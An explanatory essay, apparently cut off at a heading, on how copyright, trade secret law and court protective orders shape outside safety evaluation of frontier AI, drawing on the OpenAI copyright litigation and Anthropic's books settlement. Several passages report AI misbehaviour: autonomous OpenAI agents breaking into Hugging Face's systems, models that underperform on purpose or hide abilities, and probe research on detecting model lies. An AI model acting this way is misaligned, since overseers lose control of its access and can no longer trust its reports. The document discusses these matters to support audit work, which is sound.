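# How Intellectual Property Law Shapes the Safety Oversight of Frontier AI

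## Copyright, trade secrets, contracts and what outside safety evaluation needs

Intellectual property law gives people legal control over what they create or know, such as books, computer programs, inventions and confidential business information. Legislatures designed it to reward creation and protect investment, and most of it is much older than modern AI. It now also affects how much outsiders can learn about the safety of an AI company's models. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In an external safety evaluation, people who do not work for the developer test a model or review the developer's safety practices. They nearly always need something that the developer keeps secret or shares only on conditions.

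### Who controls what in an AI model

Copyright is the exclusive right to copy and distribute an original work, subject to exceptions. It covers the particular words or images and leaves the ideas, methods and facts behind them free for anyone to use. The main US exception is fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. (The EU has a text and data mining exception, which permits copying for automated analysis unless the rightsholder has validly opted out.)

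A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention for a limited time, and in return the inventor has to publish how it works. Trade secret law protects valuable information that its holder keeps confidential. A contract binds only the people who agree to it, but it can restrict the use of things that no intellectual property right covers. The most familiar example is the terms of service that a user accepts in order to use a model or platform.

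No single right covers an AI model as a whole. The US chapter of Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), which lawyers at the firm Sidley Austin wrote, goes through the components one by one. For the United States the position is roughly this:

| Part of the model | Copyright | Patent | What the developer relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Belongs to whoever wrote it; the developer may have a thin right in an original selection | No | Secrecy, contract |
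| Code | Yes, if a human wrote it, though the algorithm stays free | Sometimes, for a specific technical improvement | Copyright, secrecy |
| Weights | Unlikely | Unlikely | Secrecy, contract |
| Training recipe | Only the wording of documents that describe it | Possible | Secrecy, a few patents |
| Outputs | No, without a human author | No, without a human inventor | Terms of service |
| Internal test results | Only the wording of the reports | No | Secrecy, contract |

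Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, billions of them in a large model, and they hold much of what the developer has paid for. An automatic process produces them, so they have no human author, and bare numbers are not a patentable invention. *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the Texas Law Review's online edition, describes them as "neither expressive works nor discrete inventions". As of mid-2026, no US court had squarely recognised a copyright in them. A developer whose weights became common knowledge would therefore have little legal protection left, which is a good reason to guard them closely, apart from any safety concerns.

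### The trade secret test, and why developers prefer it to patents

Under US federal law and the law of most states, a trade secret has to meet two conditions. The information must have economic value because other people don't know it and can't easily find it out, and its holder must take reasonable measures to protect it. To win a lawsuit, the holder must also show misappropriation, meaning that someone acquired the information by improper means, or used or disclosed it in breach of a duty of confidence. *Developing and protecting AI systems*, a guide from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, gives hacking and breach of contract as examples. A rival who makes the same discovery independently, or works it out by studying a product (reverse engineering), has not misappropriated it.

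The "reasonable measures" condition matters a lot for outside testing because, as WIPO explains, a company that discloses information without a confidentiality agreement generally loses trade secret protection or never gets it. Even a developer that welcomes scrutiny therefore has a legal reason to make evaluators sign such an agreement before they see anything.

Information also doesn't have to lack public importance to qualify as a trade secret. Chambers counts "negative know-how", knowledge of what does not work, among the things trade secret law can cover. An internal finding that a safeguard fails would probably qualify on the same terms as a training method.

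Unlike a trade secret, a patent can be enforced against rivals who develop the same invention independently. Developers commonly patent a few technical improvements and keep the rest confidential. Part of the reason is that patent law limits what can be patented. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*, a US appeals court held that merely applying generic machine learning to a new field does not qualify for a patent. The bigger obstacle is that an applicant must publish a description detailed enough for a skilled person to reproduce the invention. The US patent office's appeal board has rejected claims from an applicant who left out the algorithm. A trade secret needs no registration, can cover plain numbers and abstract methods, and lasts as long as the information stays secret.

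The economist Birgitte Andersen, in Big Innovation Centre's *When AI Innovation Moves Beyond Intellectual Property*, calls this the erosion of the old bargain of protection in return for disclosure, and she warns that closed development leaves less room for independent verification. Her worry is fair for the spread of technical knowledge, but the loss to safety is smaller than it sounds, because patent law does not require an applicant to deposit training data or a developer to publish how its model responds to someone who wants help with a weapon.

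### What an evaluator needs to see

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists what outside evaluators could use and what a developer risks by sharing each item.

Information about training data helps evaluators guess which dangerous skills a model may have learned. For example, they can draw on an estimate of how much dual-use material (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses) got past the filters. Developers fear that competitors will use this information to copy how they choose and clean data.

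Evaluators with access to the weights, or at least to the numbers the model computes internally, can run tests that questioning the model cannot replace. They can look for internal signs of lying, or retrain the model on their own data to bring out abilities that its safety training hides. This access also puts the developer's secrets at risk, since even the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word can let an outsider work out details of its size and architecture.

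Reasoning traces are the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. They help an evaluator distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that refuses or underperforms. Safeguards include the filters that block dangerous requests and replies. Evaluators want to test the model with these filters off, then test the filters separately. Leaked details of the safeguards would help attackers more than competitors, so the risk is mainly to security, although the same confidentiality agreement will usually cover those details.

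Outside evaluators also need the developer's full internal evaluation reports, which would show whether a low score on a dangerous task reflects a real limit or a weak test. They can receive much less. For example, OpenAI once gave METR, an independent evaluation organisation, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators need time, since a few days is rarely enough to design new tests or rerun failed ones.

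In practice, developers decide how much of this to hand over. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that evaluators "rarely — if ever" receive training data, reasoning traces, model internals or even basic documentation. Charnock and colleagues, writing the same month, note some recent progress on reasoning traces. The two accounts are compatible because the pilots that *Frontier AI Auditing* describes were often short or consisted of a few fixed examples.

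An evaluator who has seen all this must also be free to publish it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, out of concern that findings could reveal trade secrets. Contracts can restrict more than trade secrets. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI let in three outside researchers and kept the right to redact any non-public information from their report. Plenty of non-public information has no economic value and would fail the trade secret test.

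How much of the list is necessary depends on the job. Goyal and colleagues built automated auditors, small neural networks that they call probes, and varied each probe's size, how many queries it could make, and how far into the target model it could look.

- One task was to estimate how differently a simple classifier treats two groups of people. More queries and bigger probes helped more than a view of the internals.
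- Another was to catch lies by four open language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. The first step inside the model made most of the difference. With kinds of lie that the probe had not met in training, deeper access did not always help.
- In the remaining task the probe had to detect whether a developer had reported the model's real answer or swapped in its answer to a different input. Here internal access was decisive.

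The fairness and swapping tasks used small classifiers that the researchers trained themselves, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to frontier models. Still, it makes sense that extra queries can adequately replace inspecting a model's internals only when the evaluator can trust the answers. Trade secrecy therefore probably hinders evaluation most when the developer's honesty is in doubt.

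### Unintended instruments

Nobody wrote copyright or trade secret law with these tests in mind. A rule made to reward creation or protect investment is an unintended instrument when it also changes disclosure, access or competition, the three channels through which intellectual property law can affect outside evaluation. Disclosure concerns what information leaves the developer, whether or not the developer chose to release it. Access concerns who may test a model, and how deeply. Competition concerns who can afford to build a model and how much pressure rivals put on each other, which affects how much time and money a developer can spend on caution.

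Copyright and confidentiality agreements can help or hinder outside safety oversight. A developer that fears a copyright suit has a reason to hide its training data. If it is sued in the US anyway, each side must give the other relevant evidence during discovery. According to Chambers, this can include training data, evaluation records, filter settings and, where relevant, even the weights. Confidentiality agreements let a developer open its model to an evaluator without giving up its secrets, but they can also stop the evaluator from warning anyone.

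Secrecy protects a developer from competition only until a rival makes the same discovery. Andersen argues that it still favours companies that already have the data and computing power, because those are much harder to reproduce than an idea.

### Should anyone use these side effects on purpose?

The best-known case for doing so is legal scholar Amanda Levendowski's *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem* (2018). The paper starts with word2vec, a Google toolkit from 2013 that represents words as numbers. Researchers found that it related "man" to "computer programmer" as it related "woman" to "homemaker". Google had trained it on Google News articles, which carried little legal risk because the company had negotiated licences with news agencies after a copyright suit. Google released the toolkit but not the articles, so outside researchers could not examine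 them for bias or add better material.

Levendowski thinks copyright routinely produces this outcome. A US court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so developers without licences turn to text that nobody is likely to sue over. One popular choice was 1.6 million emails from Enron, an energy company that collapsed amid a fraud investigation. Another was Wikipedia, where a 2011 survey found that 8.5% of editors were women. Developers that do use unlicensed works have a reason to hide it, since disclosure could expose them to liability. The people who check their systems also run a risk. A journalist who discovered that a biased system had learned from someone's photographs, and who published those photographs as evidence, could face an infringement claim. The largest companies suffer least, because they can gather data from their own users or buy it.

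She proposes fair use as the remedy, arguing that training turns works into data, a new purpose that does not replace the originals in the market. She also argues that courts should accept the copying partly because better data would make AI systems fairer. The argument is hard to dismiss, because even a court that ignores bias in a fair use case affects which data developers use and what they feel safe disclosing. The remedy also needs no new statute or agency.

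Levendowski acknowledges that courts have been more willing to excuse the copying of entire works when the copier keeps the copies out of public view. A developer can thus strengthen its fair use defence by hiding the data that an auditor would want to inspect.

Dennis Crouch's *Using Intellectual Property to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) builds on her work but reaches more cautious conclusions. Crouch, a law professor, accepts that intellectual property rights guide how companies innovate, but argues that they are not well suited to regulating AI directly because they often lack the mechanisms to address problems such as bias, privacy violations and concentrated power. He adds that excessive trade secret claims can block the oversight those problems require.

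A novelist can sue a developer for copying her book, but copyright law gives her no claim over dangerous advice from the model. If she wins, the usual remedies are money and an order to stop copying. She can also settle whenever she is offered enough money, however little the public has learned by then. Copyright cases depend on who owns what rather than on the size of the danger, which a safety regulator would use to choose its cases.

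Others go further than Crouch. The Canadian law professor Carys Craig considers copyright "neither apposite nor equipped to govern the development of AI", as PPC Land reports in *Research warns against overusing copyright law to regulate AI systems*, a summary of her work. *ARTificial*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal Forum, warns that stretching copyright to fit generative AI could harm the development of ethical AI and still fail the artists it is meant to help.

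The two camps disagree less than they appear to, because Levendowski wants to loosen copyright's restrictions, while Craig and *ARTificial* object mainly to tightening them. They still disagree about whether judges should consider harms like bias at all when deciding who may copy what, and whether doing so would make developers more open.

There is a little evidence on the second point. In June 2025 two federal judges in California called the training of language models on books transformative and found fair use on the facts before them, much as Levendowski had hoped. Seven months later, *Frontier AI Auditing* still described training data as something evaluators almost never receive. This suggests that fear of copyright suits was never the only reason developers hid it. Presumably they also want to keep good datasets from their rivals. But seven months is a short time, the rulings came from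 trial courts, and one of them left the developer exposed to liability for the pirated copies it had downloaded. Developers have not yet had the legal security needed for a fair test of Levendowski's prediction.

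## The OpenAI copyright litigation: what court-ordered disclosure reveals and to whom

Lawyers and experts for novelists and newspapers have inspected OpenAI's training data, access that safety evaluators almost never get. Judges have also ordered the company to give them more than 100 million ChatGPT conversations and parts of its president's journal. But they are looking for copied books and articles, and a court order forbids them to use confidential material outside the lawsuit.

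### Two suits that became one case

The Authors Guild, a US organisation for professional writers, sued OpenAI in September 2023. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft three months later. Both accused OpenAI of copying their works without permission to train the models behind ChatGPT. Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026) reports that in April 2025 the federal courts combined a dozen similar cases into *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* and sent them to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles disputes over evidence, and parties can ask Stein to review her orders.

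On 4 September 2026 both sides asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on points where no important fact is in real dispute. OpenAI argues that training is fair use, as two California judges found in 2025 in cases against other developers. The authors argue that downloading pirated books was infringement, whatever OpenAI did with them afterwards. The news publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) notes that, by OpenAI's count, the publishers' own experts place only 6.3 million of them in the training data.

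The US government backed OpenAI the day before the motions, telling Stein that training on copyrighted text shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, as Law360 reported in *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. On 6 November Stein approved 56 amicus briefs, which are submissions from outsiders to a case. Publishers' associations and the Writers Guilds backed the plaintiffs, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation and several library associations backed OpenAI. The Wikimedia Foundation supported neither party. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports its view that training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably is not. Stein had not ruled by mid-November.

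The Second Circuit, the appeals court above Stein's, revived a related suit on 4 December 2026. Raw Story, a news site, sued OpenAI in February 2024 under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids removing titles, author names and similar information from a work in ways that help or hide infringement. A district court dismissed the case that November because the site had not shown a concrete injury and so lacked standing. According to Raw Story (2026), the appeals court found standing plausible because the alleged removal involved unauthorised copying, a harm that courts have long recognised. It told the lower court to let the site amend its complaint.

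The decision leaves open whether OpenAI broke the law. It matters for disclosure because a plaintiff who loses this early usually gets no discovery. Raw Story's lawyers may now get to examine how OpenAI prepares web pages for training. In the news cases of the main litigation, OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes scripts that extract the readable text from a page, leave the rest behind, and are not meant to remove copyright notices, but an outsider needs the code to check that description.

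### What the plaintiffs' experts may inspect

Discovery starts when one side requests documents, data or testimony relevant to the claims. If the other side refuses, a judge decides whether it must provide them. A protective order then limits who may see sensitive material and what they may do with it, so that a developer can comply without giving up its trade secrets.

Futurism reported that the first outsiders OpenAI allowed to view its training data represented Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates and Paul Tremblay, authors who had sued the company in California. Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024) describes the terms of access. The data sat on a secured computer in OpenAI's San Francisco office, with no internet or network connection. Visitors had to show identification and sign a log and a confidentiality agreement. They could take notes but not copy training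 data into them. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that a magistrate judge adopted the arrangement as an order.

For the authors' cases in New York, the general rules come from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025), which Wang signed on 19 March 2025. It left training data to a separate protocol that the parties were still negotiating. For everything else it has three markings: "confidential", "attorneys' eyes only" and "source code". The last covers computer code and detailed descriptions of algorithms, and it comes with the tightest limits:

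- Only outside lawyers and up to three outside experts per side may see the code.
- They must give five business days' notice and work on a computer with no network connection. They may not bring in phones or cameras, and the company's staff may watch from outside the room.
- Their notes may name a function or a variable but may not contain a line of code. They can ask for printouts of up to 50 consecutive pages.

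The order also limits which experts can see the material. Before showing an expert anything from the two higher levels, a party must investigate whether that person has ever worked or consulted for a "direct competitor" of the company, which includes any company that develops AI models, tools or services to sell or offer to the public. A party can still propose such a person, but it must name them and explain the connection, and the company then has ten days to ask the judge to block the choice. This is a sensible precaution against leaks to rivals, but it also makes it harder to use people who have worked on safety at another AI company, who would be among the people most likely to recognise a dangerous practice.

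Courts have sometimes required more than inspection. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that in early 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to produce an entire dataset, English Colang, but allowed the company to keep the dataset's size and technical specifications out of the public record.

### How the judges decided the fight over chat logs

Training data can show what OpenAI copied, but the plaintiffs needed real conversations to find out whether ChatGPT repeated it to users. The news publishers alleged that OpenAI had been deleting a significant portion of those conversations since December 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *[Proposed] Order Re* (2025), a document on sampling, records a hypothetical Wang raised at a January 2025 hearing, in which someone who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might delete the chat afterwards. The surviving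 chats would then understate the copying.

On 13 May 2025 she ordered OpenAI to keep the logs it was about to delete and store them separately. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and she refused within days. It then took its objection to Stein, who upheld the order on 26 June. *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they are infringing copyright. The duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September, according to *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025).

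The parties next disputed how many logs the plaintiffs would get. The plaintiffs settled for a sample of 20 million conversations, with names and other identifying details removed, and kept the right to ask for more. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) recounts that OpenAI changed its position in October 2025. OpenAI offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works, which it said would better protect users' privacy. On 7 November, Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, reasoning that a complete analysis needed the seemingly irrelevant conversations too.

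Stein affirmed Wang's order in January 2026. He found that she had weighed privacy properly, given the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to turn over parts of its president's journal and another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against repeating protected text, as Bloomberg Law reported in *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

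Auditors have reason to welcome the November ruling, because when a company hands over only the conversations that match its own search terms, outsiders can't tell how often a problem occurs or what the search missed. The same would be true of a safety review that looked for conversations about weapons or self-harm.

### From OpenAI's server to a black bar

The number of books OpenAI downloaded from Library Genesis (LibGen), a website that distributes pirated books, shows how these rules work. Under the protective order, that number is disclosed as follows.

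1. The number starts on OpenAI's computers. Employees downloaded books in October and November 2018 and returned for more later. OpenAI deleted the files in the summer of 2022, so anyone who wants the total presumably has to work from surviving records.
2. During discovery OpenAI hands over the relevant records. It may mark them confidential if publication would harm its business.
3. An expert for the authors signs a confidentiality agreement, studies the records and writes a report. The order also covers anything that someone copies, extracts or summarises from marked material, so the number is still confidential there.
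4. The authors rely on the number in their summary judgment papers and ask the court to accept the full version under seal. OpenAI then has five business days to justify the secrecy.
5. The authors also file a public copy, in which they may hide only the protected material itself. In that copy of the Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), there is a blank where the number should be.

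An unredacted heading in the same brief reads "OpenAI Downloaded Millions of Books Without Payment". It covers books from every source, so the public learns the rough scale but not the LibGen total. Stein could still reveal the exact figure in a ruling, or it could come out at trial. The order warns both sides that the appeals court limits sealing and that Stein may refuse to keep material confidential.

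Some facts about the same downloads are unredacted in the public brief. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed two collections of books as "Books1" and "Books2". In their brief, the authors reveal that employees had called them "Libgen1" and "Libgen2", and accuse the company of renaming them to conceal piracy. The rest of the sentence making that accusation is redacted, so the public can't read all of the evidence for it.

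### What has become public, and what an evaluator could do with it

The September briefs tell outsiders a fair amount about older OpenAI models.

- GPT-1 trained on 7,000 books and nothing else. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 trained on LibGen books, and OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the book cases states that no other model in the suit did.
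- OpenAI also used Common Crawl, a public index of billions of web pages, and built its own collections of web text. PPC Land's account of the publishers' brief adds an archive of 1.8 million Times articles, which came with a licence for non-commercial research, education and technology development.
- OpenAI deleted the LibGen files because of legal concerns. According to the authors, they are the only two training collections it has ever deleted.
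- The employee in charge of improving the models' writing thought that displacing authors was "acceptable economic disruption".
- To stop its models from repeating text, OpenAI removes duplicates from the training data, trains the models to refuse requests for copyrighted material and checks their output with a filter.

Much of the internal discussion of the deletion is still hidden. In October 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over Slack messages about it. In November she extended the order to messages with the company's lawyers, which she thought were likely to bear on whether any infringement was wilful. But at a hearing in January 2026 Stein thought legal privilege might protect the lawyers' messages, though he also told OpenAI that its shifting position was "not a good look", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026).

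The list of datasets is less useful to a safety evaluator than it looks. Charnock and colleagues wanted to know how much dual-use material had got past a developer's filters. LibGen holds scientific textbooks as well as novels, so an evaluator might ask how many of the downloaded books covered virology. The authors suing OpenAI need to know only whether their own books, most of them fiction, were downloaded. The models in the suit are also old, and the newest, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, came out in 2024.

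The renaming is more useful, if the authors are right about the motive. Outsiders often have only a developer's published description of its data, so an example of a company disguising a source to avoid embarrassment or liability gives them good reason to ask for the underlying records.

The best technical find may be OpenAI's Bloom filter, a compact structure for testing whether a sequence is probably on a list. OpenAI used it because checking every answer against trillions of words of training data would be impractical. The list held sequences that the models were more likely to repeat, according to OpenAI's internal tests, so the filter depends on how good those tests were. An evaluator could also ask how good the tests behind a filter for dangerous requests were.

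Both sides also tested whether the models reproduce copyrighted text. OpenAI's expert searched 95 million ChatGPT outputs from the 20 million conversations and found 14 that repeated the authors' books almost word for word. The authors' expert gave the models passages from the books and instructed them to continue. After more than 5.3 million prompts, the longest passage he obtained was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*. Experts for several of the publishers used more than 250 million prompts and some GPT models that are not public. By OpenAI's account, they recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles.

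OpenAI treats these results as proof that its safeguards work. That may be reasonable for copyright, since a court cares about harm to the market and few readers would go to such lengths to get part of a novel. A safety evaluator would give the second kind of test much more weight, because one determined person who extracts instructions for a weapon can do serious harm even if ordinary users rarely see them. OpenAI's brief offers much less evidence on safety itself. It mentions evaluations and "red teams", people who try to break the model's safeguards, and cites praise from The New York Times, but gives no safety test results.

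The 108 million conversations would probably be more useful to an evaluator than anything in the public briefs. They could show what people ask for, when safeguards fail and whether the failures cluster. But an evaluator can use them only if a party hires her as an expert, and then only to answer questions about copying.

### Do lawsuits do the work of audits?

One argument for lawsuits as a means of oversight is that courts can force a company to disclose what it would rather withhold. Judges Wang and Stein repeatedly overruled OpenAI, which no invited evaluator can do. Before suing, the Times could only test ChatGPT as a customer, and OpenAI complained that this testing broke its terms of use. During the lawsuit, the Times's experts were able to work with non-public models.

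Litigation also has penalties for hiding or destroying evidence, and witnesses testify under oath. On 9 July 2026 the news publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, saying the company had misled the court for two years. OpenAI had claimed that it could not search its training data and logs for their articles. Vincent Monaco, an employee who testified for the company, had given five written statements. According to the publishers, Wang ordered a second round of questioning for him because of poor preparation and OpenAI's obstruction of the first. They say his new answers contradicted the company's claims. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reported that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

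If the publishers are right, cross-examination exposed something that a voluntary auditor's questionnaire would probably have missed. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026) quotes the motion, but Monaco's admission is redacted from the quoted passage. The motion was still pending in September, so it isn't clear that the threat of punishment has much force here.

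Fear of liability can also lead developers to destroy evidence before any court can protect it, which goes further than the hiding of data that Levendowski worried about. OpenAI deleted the LibGen files more than a year before the Authors Guild sued. An auditor would now find it harder to examine what GPT-3.5 had learned from them, partly because of copyright law.

The subject of the dispute also limits discovery. A judge will enforce a request that bears on copying, market harm or wilfulness. She has no reason to order tests of whether a model helps with cyberattacks or deceives its users, because the results wouldn't help her decide a copyright claim. By contrast, discovery would concern safety in the suit that California brought against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over alleged failures to build in adequate safeguards.

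The protective order in the authors' cases lets recipients use confidential material "solely" to pursue, defend or settle the litigation, with no exception for warning a regulator, a safety institute or the public. An expert who found a serious safety failure while reading chat logs for copied articles would need OpenAI's consent or the judge's permission to disclose it. Wilfully breaking the order could bring punishment for contempt of court. Without such terms, OpenAI would have fought even harder over every document, so the secrecy partly makes the access possible, but it also prevents the people who know most from warning anyone on their own authority.

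Delay is another weakness. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, counted more than 1,300 docket entries in the Times case by May 2026, with no resolution near. He argues that delay also affects the outcome, because judges become reluctant to upset an industry once so much money depends on it. His alternatives include faster court procedures and competent third-party auditors. An audit that finishes three years after a model's release can establish what the company did, but it is too late to inform the decision to release.

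On this evidence, lawsuits are good at reconstructing a company's past conduct when someone has a financial reason to pay for the work, but they are a poor way to find out whether a current model is dangerous. They could still support audits if judges unsealed more of the record, because evaluators could then check a developer's other claims against statements made under oath.

A settlement could close off that possibility. The plaintiffs are suing for money and control over their works, and they have no duty to continue until the public learns the facts. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors in 2025 shows how large an offer can be. A settlement normally leads to the dismissal of all claims, and under the New York order the authors' lawyers and experts would then have 60 days to return or destroy the confidential material. Any copies they kept in their case archives would stay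 confidential.

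## The Anthropic books settlement: what copyright liability does to competition and pace

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calls it the largest recovery ever in a copyright suit. A bill of that size could slow a developer down or keep smaller ones out of the market, and either would affect how much time and money companies have for safety testing. Anthropic could afford the sum. A more serious legal risk is that a court will treat a model as an unlawful copy of the books it was trained on and order the developer to withdraw it.

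### What Judge Alsup allowed

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in San Francisco in August 2024. Judge William Alsup ruled on 23 June 2025, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes how the company got its books. In early 2021 a cofounder downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. He downloaded at least five million more copies from LibGen that June, and a year later Anthropic added at least two million from Pirate Library Mirror. In 2024 the company instead bought millions of printed books, many second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

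Alsup analysed each use of the books separately:

- **Training** was fair use. He called it transformative, "spectacularly so", and stressed that the authors had not accused Claude, Anthropic's AI system, of giving users copies of their books.
- **Scanning purchased books** was fair use for a narrower reason. One digital copy replaced one paper copy and stayed inside the company.
- **Keeping a pirated library** was not fair use. Anthropic planned to store the files "forever", including books it had decided not to train on, and each file replaced a copy it could have bought.

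He ordered a trial on the pirated copies, but the parties settled that August. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) requires Anthropic to pay about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books from LibGen and PiLiMi and to destroy the pirated files. In return, the owners give up their claims over past copying and training, but keep any claims over Claude's outputs and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. One author asked the judge to order the models deleted too, and she replied that this went beyond the settlement.

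Owners of 1,802 works opted out. Some have sued separately, and PayAuthors' *Joint filing* (2026) reports that they and Anthropic agreed to mediation by June 2027. Two law firms have appealed over their exclusion from the fees, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*, and a class member who wanted better terms has appealed too. Despite the appeals, the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website listed the week of 23 November 2026 as the expected date of the first payments.

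Outsiders learned in detail from the case how Anthropic acquired books, but much less about which ones it trained on. Alsup complained that the company had resisted putting this on the record. It had given the plaintiffs a spreadsheet showing the mix of data behind various models, then demanded it back. The approval order repeats Anthropic's statement that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi went into any language model it released commercially. Alsup found that Anthropic had trained several models on portions of both, so the statement can be true only if it never released those models commercially. The statement doesn't mention Books3. To check any of this, a safety evaluator would need the internal records, and would no longer have the pirated files to compare them with.

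### Judge Chhabria's market dilution theory

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors had sued over Llama, Meta's family of language models. He also found fair use on the facts, but thought unlicensed training would be illegal in most cases. His main reason was market dilution, as Mass Law Blog's *Kadrey v. Meta* explains. A model trained on copyrighted books lets people produce huge numbers of competing books, which may reduce sales of the originals even if the model never repeats a sentence from them.

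Alsup had rejected a similar argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well could lead to competing books. Chhabria answered that teaching children is "not remotely like" building a product that lets one person generate countless books, as quoted in Dorrell's *The AI copyright question has no easy answers*. Chhabria is surely right about the difference in scale. It is less clear whether that difference matters legally, because copyright protects authors from copying but has not usually protected them from competition.

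Meta won because the authors had hardly argued dilution. They relied on press reports about AI novels on Amazon, while Meta produced data showing no effect on their sales. A better-prepared plaintiff would have to show that a particular model can write full-length books in the same genre, that these books sell in large numbers, and that readers choose them over the plaintiff's. She would also have to show that the model's advantage comes from her writing rather than from older books that anyone may copy. Dorrell quotes the copyright scholar Andres Guadamuz, who doubts that market harm will become the main issue in future cases.

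The judges also disagreed about piracy. Meta had used pirate libraries too, but Chhabria treated the downloading as part of the training, according to American Action Forum's *The Future of AI Copyright Litigation*. So similar conduct exposed Anthropic to enormous damages but left Meta's fair use defence intact. No appeals court has resolved the disagreement, and the fair use motions pending in New York may produce a third approach.

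If other courts adopt the dilution theory, developers of the most capable and popular models will probably face the greatest liability. A university's research model with few users would have little effect on the market for novels.

### Would $1.5 billion slow anyone down?

At the legal maximum of $150,000 per work, Anthropic would have owed about $72 billion for the 482,460 books, compared with $362 million at the usual minimum of $750. Anthropic could not have survived paying the higher amount in 2025. Alsup's order put its revenue at "over one billion dollars" a year, and by August the company reported an annual rate above $5 billion. In the week the size of the settlement became public, Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion from investors.

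Anthropic's finances have since changed greatly. Euronews' *Anthropic revenue jumps 46% ahead of $2 trillion IPO bid* (2026) gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that sales were running at about $81 billion a year by the end of October, and that the company had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing. Mowshowitz (2026), discussing the company's prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

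| Compared with | Amount | The $1.5 billion settlement is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's funding round, September 2025 | $13 billion | 12% |
| Its annual rate of revenue, August 2025 | $5 billion | 30%, or 16 weeks of sales |
| Its annual rate of revenue, October 2026 | $81 billion | 2%, or a week of sales |
| Its funds on hand, October 2026 prospectus | $131 billion | 1% |
| Its purchase and lease commitments | $900.9 billion | 0.2% |
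| An imaginary start-up's entire budget | $20 million | 75 times as much |

Anthropic is also paying in stages. AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* lists a last instalment of $450 million, due in September 2027, or about two days of sales at the October 2026 rate. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out a plan to sell new shares worth about $59 billion at the middle of the price range, roughly forty times the whole settlement.

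The start-up's position depends on how it gets its books. Alsup noted that a developer mixing books with other text would still need hundreds of thousands of books. If the start-up pirated 200,000 registered books and later settled at Anthropic's price per book, it would owe $600 million and close. If it instead bought second-hand copies at an assumed $10 each, it would pay $2 million plus the cost of scanning. Buying and scanning is lawful under Alsup's ruling, so even fairly small companies can afford to comply with his version of copyright law, though they might not be able to afford a licence for every book if the law required one.

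### Who falls behind?

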